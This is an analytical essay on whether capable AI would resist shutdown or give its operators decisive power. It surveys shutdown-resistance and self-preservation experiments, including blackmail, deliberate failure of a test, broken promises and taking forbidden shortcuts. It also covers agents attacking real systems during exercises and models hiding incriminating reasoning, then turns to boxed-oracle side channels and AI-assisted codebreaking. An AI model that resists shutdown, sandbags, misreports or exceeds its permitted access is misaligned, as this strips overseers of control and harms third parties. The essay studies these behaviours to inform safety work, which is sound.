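The cauldron derivation is a proof about maximisers, so it applies to today's language models only as far as they behave like maximisers. Developers train these models to predict text and then reward them for good answers and completed jobs. This training doesn't require a model to rank every possible future and pick the best.

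Soares separately argued that a trained AI might acquire goals that match its developers' during training but diverge from them in new situations. He compared this to natural selection, which shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet humans ended up valuing love, food and fun for their own sake, and they use birth control. This is a good reason to expect surprises, but it does not show that the AI would pursue such goals without limit.

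Thorstad adds that staying switched on may help with one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on might do harm. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found but drops it when he tells it to.

Thorstad makes similar objections to two mathematical results. Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects to do better if its shutdown button isn't pressed will act to prevent it from being pressed. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, and Thorstad replies that an agent that cares about obeying a request would not meet that condition. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that every reward function consistent with an AI's training is equally likely to be the one it learned,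 and showed that in some new situations most of these functions would favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because current models apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

These objections count against the claim that almost any capable AI would resist shutdown. They don't settle how a model behaves when developers reward it heavily for finishing its work. The best evidence on that question comes from experiments.

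### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, ran the best-known experiment on whether AI models resist shutdown. Thorstad recounts how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen leading models solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

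Clearer instructions sharply reduced resistance in two of the three models. When the user's message told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the message added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the work. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent once the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

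*The Law of Stop* (2026) highlights Palisade's finding that most models also resisted more when the researchers moved the order into the system prompt. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to outrank the user's, so the order should have been more effective there. That should trouble anyone who relies on an instruction as an off switch.

In July 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rebuilt the test to find out why models resist shutdown. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro under each set of instructions. The team used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting a run as compliant only if the model called for the shutdown immediately, without looking around first. Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs with no warning, and in 84 per cent when warned that it must allow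 a shutdown. When the team spelled out that shutdown took precedence and how to comply, Gemini complied in 100 per cent of runs.

Gemini still complied with the shutdown order 100 per cent of the time when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs. All three models also complied every time the shutdown order came after they had submitted their answers.

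The team concluded that the models were trying to finish the maths with no clear indication of which instruction took priority, and that the test gave little evidence of a survival drive. They did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown was part of the puzzle. It did so in a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning and in 89 per cent of those with one, though there were fewer runs in the second group.

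A reader replied that "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis, arguing that the models noticed that avoiding shutdown would help them finish but gave more weight to an explicit order against it. Another commenter thought the experiment was evidence only that models resist shutdown when it would interrupt their present task, not that they have a general tendency to stay switched on. The first reader answered that the classic argument had only ever needed resistance for the sake of the present task.

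The reader seems right on that last point. Soares's broom has no survival drive either, so the finding that models resist for the sake of their work is roughly what his argument predicts. The models' response to a clear order fits his argument less well. A system devoted only to the maths score would have carried on despite the order, but these models treated obedience as part of what they were supposed to do. That is encouraging for operators who foresee the conflict and write an instruction to cover it.

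More dramatic tests are harder to interpret. In one, an early Claude 4 model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) judges self-preservation only "weakly plausible" from such evidence. In these scenarios, a model could preserve its goal only by acting harmfully, and some models may have been playing a role.

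### Ordinary jobs with a forbidden shortcut

To avoid such theatrical set-ups, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven routine computing jobs. In one, a cloud service was about to run out of budget. The official solution was to scale down services and request more money, and the forbidden one was to take credits from another team without approval. Each job had eight versions, and each model did every version three times, for 1,680 runs in all.

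The models took a shortcut of this kind in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Shortcuts increased most when the official route could not work, rising from 4 runs in 210 to 37 with everything else unchanged. In most of the cases that the researchers confirmed from the logs, the model had tried the official route first. Faced with the same budget shortfall, GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished.

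Among versions that permitted the shortcut, the models also used it 7.6 percentage points less often when it no longer helped with the job. Telling them that success was critical made no difference to how often they used it. This is not evidence against the theory, because multiplying all of a maximiser's scores by a thousand would not change its choices. But a system that cared only about finishing should have taken the shortcut almost every time the official route failed, and these models usually did not.

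Instructions helped here too. In a small follow-up, the two Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did a boundary written into the prompt and an approved way to report that the job was stuck. The reporting option seems especially relevant to a task AI because it makes admitting failure an acceptable way to end the task.

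Resistance is more common when the decision concerns the model itself. In *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), simulated users asked AI agents to make such decisions, such as whether to shut down, hand over to a replacement or report their own faults. Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, the agents delayed, argued against or blocked the outcome the user needed in 26.4 per cent of cases. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When agents resisted, the outcome never happened in 70 per cent of cases.

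The agents resisted most often, in 69 per cent of runs, when asked to give up access or computing power. This fits the theory, since resources help with nearly any job. But the agents' stated reasons were mixed. They cited their own fate in 37 per cent of resisting cases, the task in 30 per cent and other people in 19 per cent. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, the share of all runs in which agents resisted and cited their own fate fell from 10 to 3 per cent, while the share in which they resisted and cited the task stayed at 12 per cent.

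Matched scenarios also suggest that this behaviour has more than one cause. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 per cent of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 per cent when it would not. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself resisted in 10 per cent of runs, but in 54 per cent when its memory held a free clinic's only copy of some notes. The agents seem to be protecting themselves in the first pair, which Google DeepMind's maths test gave little reason to expect, and the clinic in the second.

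The overall rate of resistance is probably higher than operators would see in ordinary use. The researchers set every pressure towards resistance high in their basic scenarios, and counted protests and delays as resistance, as well as sabotage. Claude Haiku 5.5, which resisted in 61 per cent of runs, often just handed the decision back to the user. Even so, the conversation alone would not have reliably revealed resistance, because in 35 per cent of resisting cases the agent promised to take the necessary step and never took it.

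### Exercises that reached the real world

All these tests took place in controlled settings, but in 2026 several models from the AI company Anthropic went beyond such a setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve a secret from a practice target, about as clearly finite as a task can be. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected, and they attacked real organisations' systems.

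In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and along the way it tried to obtain money and accounts that the exercise had not provided. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were not. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence became unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays that included clues that the attack was unauthorised.

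Anthropic blamed biased reasoning and reckless pursuit of the task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they did. The prompts had not specified which systems were off limits, and the models lacked the protections that Anthropic builds into its public products. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

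These incidents are the closest real counterpart to the cauldron. A small goal led a model to seek resources and harm strangers, although no one could find a larger goal behind its actions. The incidents fall well short of what the full argument predicts, because the models did not try to gain lasting power or prevent their own shutdown, and one of them stopped when it identified its targets as real. Its stopping may have been luck, since it continued in most replays from the same point.

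Newer models do better on these measures, though not steadily. *Overview*, an independent summary of the system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, puts the model's rate of destructive actions at 0.8 per cent, down from 25 per cent two generations earlier. In the card for the later Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged that the model still sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions", but it has since said that its testing before release gave no warning of anything as severe as the incidents. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

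OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports similar progress. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Clearer rules also seem to help. According to MindStudio, a software company, Astra went outside the permitted scope of simulated cybersecurity exercises in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 after researchers made the prohibition more explicit.

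Some of this improvement may be hard to verify. OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and better able to control what it writes there. Transformer reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, noted that Astra often considers whether its environment is simulated. A model that misbehaves only because it thinks its environment is simulated might behave better outside the laboratory, but the institute also pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly called their surroundings simulated just before exceeding their permitted limits in the real world.

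## The case that a system restricted enough to be safe would not be decisive

Operators who can't trust a superintelligence to stop could try to take away its means of doing harm, for example by cutting it off from machinery, limiting what it can tell them, or confining it to a single subject. Yudkowsky thinks such plans nearly always fail because the system is either still dangerous or too restricted for its operators to do anything important with it. An AI whose restrictions hold gains no power for itself, so the dispute is over whether its operators would gain any.

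### From a box on the Moon to a single bit

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents the argument as a dialogue. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety will depend on how well its designers can give it the goal of answering and nothing else. He also thinks she is giving up a lot, because an AI that can build nanotechnology might protect the world from other superintelligences, while somebody would have to turn an oracle's answers into that protection. If they did so by asking how to build an intelligent nanotechnological system, they might as well have built a genie. Bob would not give up that much for an oracle that was only 0.01 per cent safer.

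Alice therefore adds restrictions, and Bob looks for a way round each one:

| Alice's restriction | Bob's objection |
|---|---|
| Seal the computer in a chamber on the Moon with one radio link | It might alter the radio signal through the currents in its own transistors |
| Run it inside three layers of simulation and hide the hardware from it | It can manipulate the people who read its answers |
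| Tell it nothing about people | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
| Allow answers of only a few bits | It can send information through the time it takes to answer |
| Fix the timing, and ask only which of two policies would better end the danger from AI | It may choose the answer that leads to a hostile AI later |

In Alice's last design, the AI gives no opinions. The operators choose a theorem in advance, and the AI looks for a proof in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for almost all of ordinary mathematics. A separate program checks the proof and outputs 1 if every step is valid and 0 if not. Thermite then destroys the checker, and nobody sees the proof. Bob agrees that this "might actually work", but says it is now useless.

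It might work because the axioms determine whether a proof exists, and the AI can't change that. If there is no proof, even a superintelligence can't make a sound checker output 1. If there is one, the AI can only choose whether to supply it. When Alice asked about the two policies, by contrast, the AI could have given either answer.

Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She says the machine could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob accepts that it might put some fields decades ahead, but he thinks MIRI's own field would gain perhaps a week or a month, because its researchers spend most of their time working out what to prove and almost never have an exact statement waiting for a proof. When Alice offers to let the AI suggest theorems, Bob replies that this would again give it a rich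 channel to the outside, which it might use to slip a hidden flaw into the design of future AI.

### What one bit at a time can buy

Bob calls the machine useless because it offers no pivotal act, but a reader's comment on the dialogue suggests that it could still give its operators an advantage over other people. The reader pointed out that someone can recover a whole solution from yes-or-no answers by asking whether any solution starts with 1, or with 0, and then asking about each later digit in the same way.

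RSA is a widely used system for encrypting data and signing it digitally. Each RSA key contains a public number *N*, which is the product of two secret primes. In a 2,048-bit key, the smaller prime is at most 1,024 bits long. The operators could ask the oracle to prove either that this prime is below some number *M* or that it is not. Once the AI has found the primes, it can give a short proof of whichever statement is true. Each answer can halve the range of possible values, so about 1,024 answers would reveal the prime and allow the operators to work out the private key.

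Arithmetic determines each of those answers, so the AI could withhold them but not change them. The operators would use up a thousand checkers if they insisted on the thermite. The plan also depends on the AI being able to factor such numbers, which may be beyond even a superintelligence on ordinary computers. If it can, a machine about as safe as Bob could ask for would let its owners read other people's secrets. That would give them a real advantage over everyone who relied on RSA, though it would not protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence.

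### Why Yudkowsky expects no exception

Yudkowsky repeated the general claim in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin": "There are no pivotal weak uses." He wrote that building something safe is easy, because a sponge is safe, but that owning a sponge does not prevent another company from destroying the world six months later.

He had two main reasons for thinking that nobody will find an act weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be decisive. First, people who want to stop dangerous AI projects face opponents about as capable as they are, so they would need a machine that can do things they could not work out themselves. Such a machine would be too capable for weakness alone to make it safe. Second, developers can't let an AI fail a million times at building nanotechnology, so it would have to learn in safe settings and apply what it learned in a dangerous one.

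Yudkowsky's reasoning about weakness is persuasive, but it does not cover Alice's last design, an AI that may be extremely powerful but is made safe by its narrow output channel. The case against such machines rests on nobody having found a pivotal use for one, as Arbital acknowledges. It says that if a reader thought of a spectacularly clever use for the provability oracle, MIRI would reclassify the oracle as a high-priority line of research.

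His point about training even makes mathematics a sensible place to look for an exception. A failed proof harms nobody, a checker can reject it almost at once, and an AI can make millions of attempts.

### The search for a theorem that would save the world

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised this possibility in September 2021, in the first of a series of online conversations that MIRI arranged. As he and Yudkowsky discussed how hard it would be to align AI, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky's view did not rule this out, and he said that if such an AI could save the world just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, the idea would "immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research to pursue".

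Yudkowsky imagined aliens offering an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. Developers might build a comparatively shallow system that learned a vast number of proof patterns by practising against itself and searched through them very deeply. It might find the proof without understanding mathematics as well as people do. He was not sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out.

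Ngo had in mind a more ambitious system than a narrow theorem-prover, one that understood mathematics better than people but perhaps understood nothing else. Yudkowsky doubted that such understanding would stay separate from other abilities, much as an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He also thought that helping people solve alignment had little in common with proving one fixed theorem. They agreed that a narrow theorem-prover might be possible, but neither had a real-world way to use a finished proof to make the world safer.

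The forum post *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes using a mathematical AI to earn more than $100 billion, for example in finance or materials science, and spending it on a private or multinational intelligence agency that would look for dangerous AI research. The AI would help the agency by attacking common forms of cryptography and finding software flaws that the makers don't know about. The agency would then build support for an international ban and help enforce it.

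$100 billion would be enough to fund the agency. By the author's figures, the US National Security Agency (NSA) spends $10 billion a year and the Central Intelligence Agency $15 billion, so that sum would cover both for four years. The ban is the weak part, and the author admitted to having thought much less about it. A commenter objected that these were two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. The author agreed, and added that a very rich backer could start on the second without waiting for the AI.

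Given that concession, the proposal fails as a pivotal act. The mathematics would provide money and information, but governments would still have to agree to a ban that they could agree to today. The plan is more plausible as a route to power for its operators. A private group that could read its opponents' messages would have great influence, though it would still depend on the states in which it worked. Another commenter warned that someone would try to steal the machine. The author expected that only a state could succeed, but states are the actors that such an agency would alarm.

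A second forum proposal, written in reply to "AGI Ruin", would get much more out of a boxed AI by using *interactive proofs*, in which the AI exchanges messages with a small trusted program. The program bases its questions on random numbers that the AI can't see, so it will almost certainly catch a false claim. A well-known theorem shows that a fast program can use this method to check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomically long time.

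The operators could ask for a complete design by writing an exact specification and requesting the shortest design that meets it, or the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short. Only one design fits that description, so the AI could not substitute one with a hidden trap.

The proposer thought that such a system could plainly find software flaws and break ciphers, but that this would probably not be pivotal. A working design for nanotechnology clearly would be, but somebody would first have to define a nanomachine and its surroundings mathematically, and the proposer did not know whether anyone could. Any variable the definition left out could take any value. If the system returned the alphabetically first design that fit the definition, that design would not be malicious, but nobody would have selected it for being harmless either.

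The AI might also steer its operators towards the project it preferred by answering some requests and appearing to fail at others. The proposer considered this potentially fatal and suggested two partial remedies: settling the list of questions in advance, and no longer using any AI that seemed to be holding back. Neither is reliable, because the operators can't tell whether a superintelligence is withholding an answer or can't find one.

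This second proposal is the best candidate for an exception to Yudkowsky's rule. If people could completely specify a useful molecular machine, a prover in a box might give them decisive power. But nobody has yet written down the question they would give the prover, and Alice's idea has the same gap.

### The Riemann hypothesis, proved

The Riemann hypothesis, Alice's example, dates from 1859 and concerns the points at which a certain function equals zero. Those points govern how the prime numbers are spread out. Arbital lists a proof of the hypothesis among events that would not change humanity's long-run prospects. The example is no longer hypothetical, because on 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge had guided the approach by analogy with a simpler problem, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the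 finish line".

The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the Lean community had verified it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately ran all 175,187 files through Lean's central checking program, and ran the parts that the main theorems depend on through another, independently written checker. Neither program found an error. This closely resembles the checker in the dialogue, since mathematicians could accept the result before anyone understood it, except that Alpöge published the proof instead of burning it.

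Nobody gained any visible power over anyone else in the first two weeks, and Bob's answer to Alice has held up. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and that hundreds of papers and books had explored its consequences. They would have learned almost nothing new from a checker that output 1. They hope instead for new ideas in the proof itself, which Alice's design destroys.

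Those ideas are hard to extract even from a complete proof. Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages long, yet it still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not fully prove, and it relies on the Lean files for the missing parts. Two weeks is a short time, and practical uses may appear as people understand more of the proof.

The result still alarmed Yudkowsky. In a reaction that Mowshowitz quotes, he compared it to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is below weapons grade. He was worried about the methods behind the proof, which he expected to work for anything that developers can definitely test, including making AI better at building AI. Williams thought he might be right, but said the ability might not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. On either view, as in the strawberry example, any power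 comes from what the machine's owners could ask it to do next.

Alice's larger claim is that a machine could greatly advance the whole of mathematics. One theorem tests that claim only narrowly, but the results of autumn 2026 provided a broader test. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts that OpenAI announced on 6 October, each of which solved a well-known open problem.

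None of this has visibly given OpenAI power over anyone either. Birch (2026) pointed out in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the October release did not include cryptography, a branch of mathematics with an obvious use against other people. He also passed on reports that AI companies had quietly begun testing whether their unreleased models could break important cryptographic systems.

### From theorems to ciphers

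Cryptography is different because a cipher's designers publish the exact mathematical problem that an attacker must solve. Bob's complaint that researchers rarely know which theorem they need therefore does not apply to a codebreaker.

For RSA, the problem is to factor *N*. The public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020, and it fell twice in September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its AI agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The AI adapted existing software to run on GPUs and did not invent a new way to factor. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) puts the 896-bit run at ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or roughly 1,100 chips running continuously for that time.

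The best known method on ordinary computers, the number field sieve, takes a number of steps that grows roughly as

exp[1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula leaves out smaller terms, so it gives only rough comparisons:

| Key size | Work compared with 896 bits | Approximate GPU-years |
|---|---|---|
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 times | 900 |
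| 2,048 bits | 35 billion times | 1 trillion |

Breaking a 1,024-bit key, which takes 900 GPU-years, would take about three days on 100,000 chips if the work were shared perfectly. Weis therefore warned that many organisations with large GPU fleets could now break keys of this size. Breaking a 2,048-bit key, the size now in common use, would take a trillion GPU-years, or ten thousand years on 100 million chips, so the same software is no threat to these keys.

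In November Google Research published six AI-generated papers on the number field sieve, and some people took them as a sign that AI had broken RSA. Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger explained in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) that the papers had only proved the method's running time without relying on unproven assumptions. These results are about codebreaking, but they don't help anyone break codes.

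Google DeepMind's agents, working with human cryptographers, found two weaknesses that make 1,024-bit RSA easier to attack. One helps an attacker forge signatures despite older protections, and the other helps factor many keys together. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, stresses that keys of 2,048 bits and above remain secure. A single forgery takes four billion queries, according to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. At a thousand queries a second, that would take about 46 days of uninterrupted querying, which an alert owner of the target system should notice.

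The most dramatic published break was of HAWK, a digital signature scheme still under review as a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. Experts had studied it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how a researcher working with the model Claude Mythos Preview halved its effective key size. Birch reports that, for the smallest test version, the work of recovering a key fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. According to Birch, the model worked for about 60 hours, largely on its own, and HAWK's designers then withdrew the scheme.

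Anthropic's later attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of several new standards, is more important in theory but less important in practice. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside experts, the attack requires a large quantum computer, which nobody has, and would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest keys in the standards. CIRG also mentions slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers on the same family of schemes. These use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain logical puzzles are, so results in pure mathematics can contribute to codebreaking within months.

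General-purpose models produced all these results, usually with experts choosing the targets. The results are therefore evidence about how useful mathematical output is, not about whether a system that knew only mathematics would be safe. They suggest that Bob was too quick to call such output useless, at least for operators who want an advantage over other people. The published attacks give only a small advantage, because they apply to old keys, an abandoned scheme or computers that do not exist.

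### A weakness that only a few people know

An attack is most useful to its owners while nobody else knows about it. Two companies were in that position in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and were unrelated to the published lattice attack.

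Outsiders don't have enough information to judge how much power this represents. Neither the companies nor the government have identified the affected standards or revealed whether the flaws weaken them or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). NSA guidance issued at the same time is mildly reassuring about RSA, because it suggests 3,072-bit RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that can't yet change over (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agency would be unlikely to recommend them if it thought anyone could now factor numbers of that size.

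Suppose, though, that a laboratory did have a fast way to break the public-key systems in use today. *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a period in which whoever controlled such a method could get into anything from banking apps to web browsers. They could read rivals' plans, impersonate officials and perhaps steal other companies' AI models. No theorem has yet given anyone nearly this much power, but a machine confined to mathematics could in principle provide it. Even so, the method would not stop a rival from training an AI on computers disconnected from the internet, so its owners would need some other way to turn access into control.

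The advantage of being able to break current encryption would also start to shrink once other people suspected that someone could do it. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to new cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. US government agencies have until 2035 to finish, although the deadlines for their most valuable systems fall in 2030 and 2031. New ciphers can't protect messages that someone has already copied, and the NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later.

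## The case that no bounded task is decisive against capable rivals

The value of a secret way to break codes depends on how quickly everyone else changes their codes. Some critics apply the same reasoning to anything a task AI could produce. They argue that even if the AI were brilliant and obedient, its operators would still face rivals with spies, missiles and AI of their own, and have to build things in the physical world.

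The advantage in question would belong to the AI's operators, not the AI. In most of this literature the operators are a state, because a company with such an AI would have to deal with its own government before it could dominate any other.

### Defeating a nuclear power

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set two conditions for a superintelligence to give the first state that builds it a decisive military advantage. It must produce a sudden leap in military ability, because rivals could match or stop a gradual improvement. It must also let that state prevent a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. Katzke and Futerman assume that a superintelligence would meet both conditions, as a concession to people who want the United States to race for one. They then argue that such a race would be self-defeating.

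The nuclear condition is very demanding, because a country that expected to win an all-out war might still refuse to risk one large city. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the operators' new weapons stop each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none gets through is *p*²⁰⁰:

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|
| 99% | 13% |
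| 99.9% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 98% |

In practice, the chances of stopping each warhead are not independent. A single cyberattack on the rival's command system might stop every warhead at once, and a submarine the attacker overlooked might carry a dozen. The operators also could not rehearse the whole attack against a real opponent, so their first attempt would have to succeed.

AI might still make this possible. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine sensors that reveal every submarine, systems that locate every mobile launcher, and a missile defence that stops anything the rival still fires. They call this a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries with cyberweapons or drones but leaves their nuclear deterrent intact. Only a strategic monopoly fits Bostrom's definition of a decisive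 strategic advantage. The operators of a task AI that could destroy a country's power grid would still have to fear that country's missiles.

The operators' AI may also have to be far better than their rivals' AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that very advanced AI could probably overwhelm a country with today's systems, but they doubt that it could overwhelm one whose systems were only slightly less advanced. If AI improves through a long series of levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, although no single step between them would be decisive.

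Even sole possession of a new weapon may not be decisive. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) points out that chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, that the first atomic bomb exploded only in 1945, and that the United States did not then gain control of the world. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, since a state can hold a decisive advantage without using it. Wu's more useful point is that rivals need only a way to resist, which usually takes less time to develop than a way to dominate.

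### From a design to a working machine

Operators can ask a task AI to build something as well as design it, but it would still have to wait for parts and test results. An engineer who criticised pivotal acts in an online discussion estimated from experience that thinking of a solution takes less than 1 per cent of the effort of building a working system. By that estimate, speeding up only that step would save almost nothing, but a superhuman engineer should also be better at working out why something failed and how to fix it, which takes up much of the remaining effort.

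A rough formula separates what intelligence can speed up from what it can't:

development time = number of test rounds × time per round

The engineer wrote during the chip shortage of the early 2020s, when some electronic components took a year to arrive. Even before the shortage, they took 12 to 15 weeks. If each round of testing needs new parts that take 13 weeks, a project with ten rounds lasts two and a half years. A superhuman engineer who foresaw most of the faults might need only two rounds, which would take six months. It could shorten each round by choosing designs that use parts already in stock. But it would still need experiments to settle questions that known physics leaves open.

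Making the product in large numbers adds further delay. The engineer thinks an AI could not simply hack into a factory and order it to produce something else, because even highly automated factories make a fixed range of products and need people to supply the materials, adjust the machines and finish the assembly. Somebody would first have to build a more flexible factory out of what exists now.

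The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI methods advance faster than developers can turn them into useful products, and that people and organisations adopt those products more slowly still. Their argument is more convincing for a whole economy than for a single weapon. Operators who want a missile defence don't need millions of businesses to change how they work, and a government that feared for its survival could waive many of the rules that normally slow construction.

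Self-replication could remove most of the factory problem. If a machine and all its copies each made one copy a day, there would be about 1.07 billion (2³⁰) of them after thirty days. Bacteria multiply much faster, so physics does not forbid it, and Yudkowsky's swarm of chip-melting nanomachines relies on the same principle. The main delay would then be developing the first working machine in the laboratory, which would depend on how many rounds of testing a superhuman engineer needs.

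### Three clocks

Whether any of these delays would save a rival depends on how long the rival needs. A simple model starts three clocks when the AI delivers its output:

- *T* is the time until that output has its decisive effect.
- *L* is the rival's lag, the time until it has a comparable AI.
- *D* is the time the rival needs to detect the project and respond.

The operators succeed only if *T* < *L* + *C* and *T* < *D*, where *C* is the time the rival needs to put a defence in place after getting its own AI. If *T* is longer than *L* + *C*, the rival can ask its AI for a defence and have it in place before the operators finish. If *T* is longer than *D*, the rival can attack the project first. *C* gives the operators some extra time, but Wu's point about resistance implies that it will usually be shorter than *T*.

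Yudkowsky's window of three months to two years before dangerous AGI spreads gives a range for *L*. *T* depends on the task. A software attack might take two weeks. A large industrial site takes much longer, and data centres give some idea of how long. *Huawei Horinger*, the research group Epoch AI's page on a Chinese data centre, gives an average time of about two years from starting a building's shell to running it near full capacity.

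| | Software attack (*T* = 2 weeks) | Large industrial site (*T* = 24 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival 3 months behind | In time | Far too late |
| Rival 24 months behind | In time | No margin |
| Rival detects and responds within 9 months | In time | Too late |

The nine months are only an assumption, but building sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI has followed Horinger in satellite images since workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and can tell a building is in use from traces of spinning fans on its cooling towers. An intelligence agency could presumably do at least as well.

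Software attacks pass all three tests easily, and AI is making them faster. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes from six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

But speed alone does not make an attack decisive. The operators would have to reach computers that are not connected to the internet, destroy backups, and do lasting damage to hardware before anyone reacted. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. It attacked one kind of equipment at a known site, and the engineer estimated that it damaged perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cyberattacks have rarely had very large effects, even in wars involving leading cyber powers. A superintelligence might do far better,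 but it would also have to deal with the rival's nuclear weapons.

No task that people can describe looks both fast and decisive. Building a self-replicating machine could be an exception if the operators could get the first copy working within a few months. The model can't rule that out, and under it the claim about decisive power depends heavily on exceptions of this kind.

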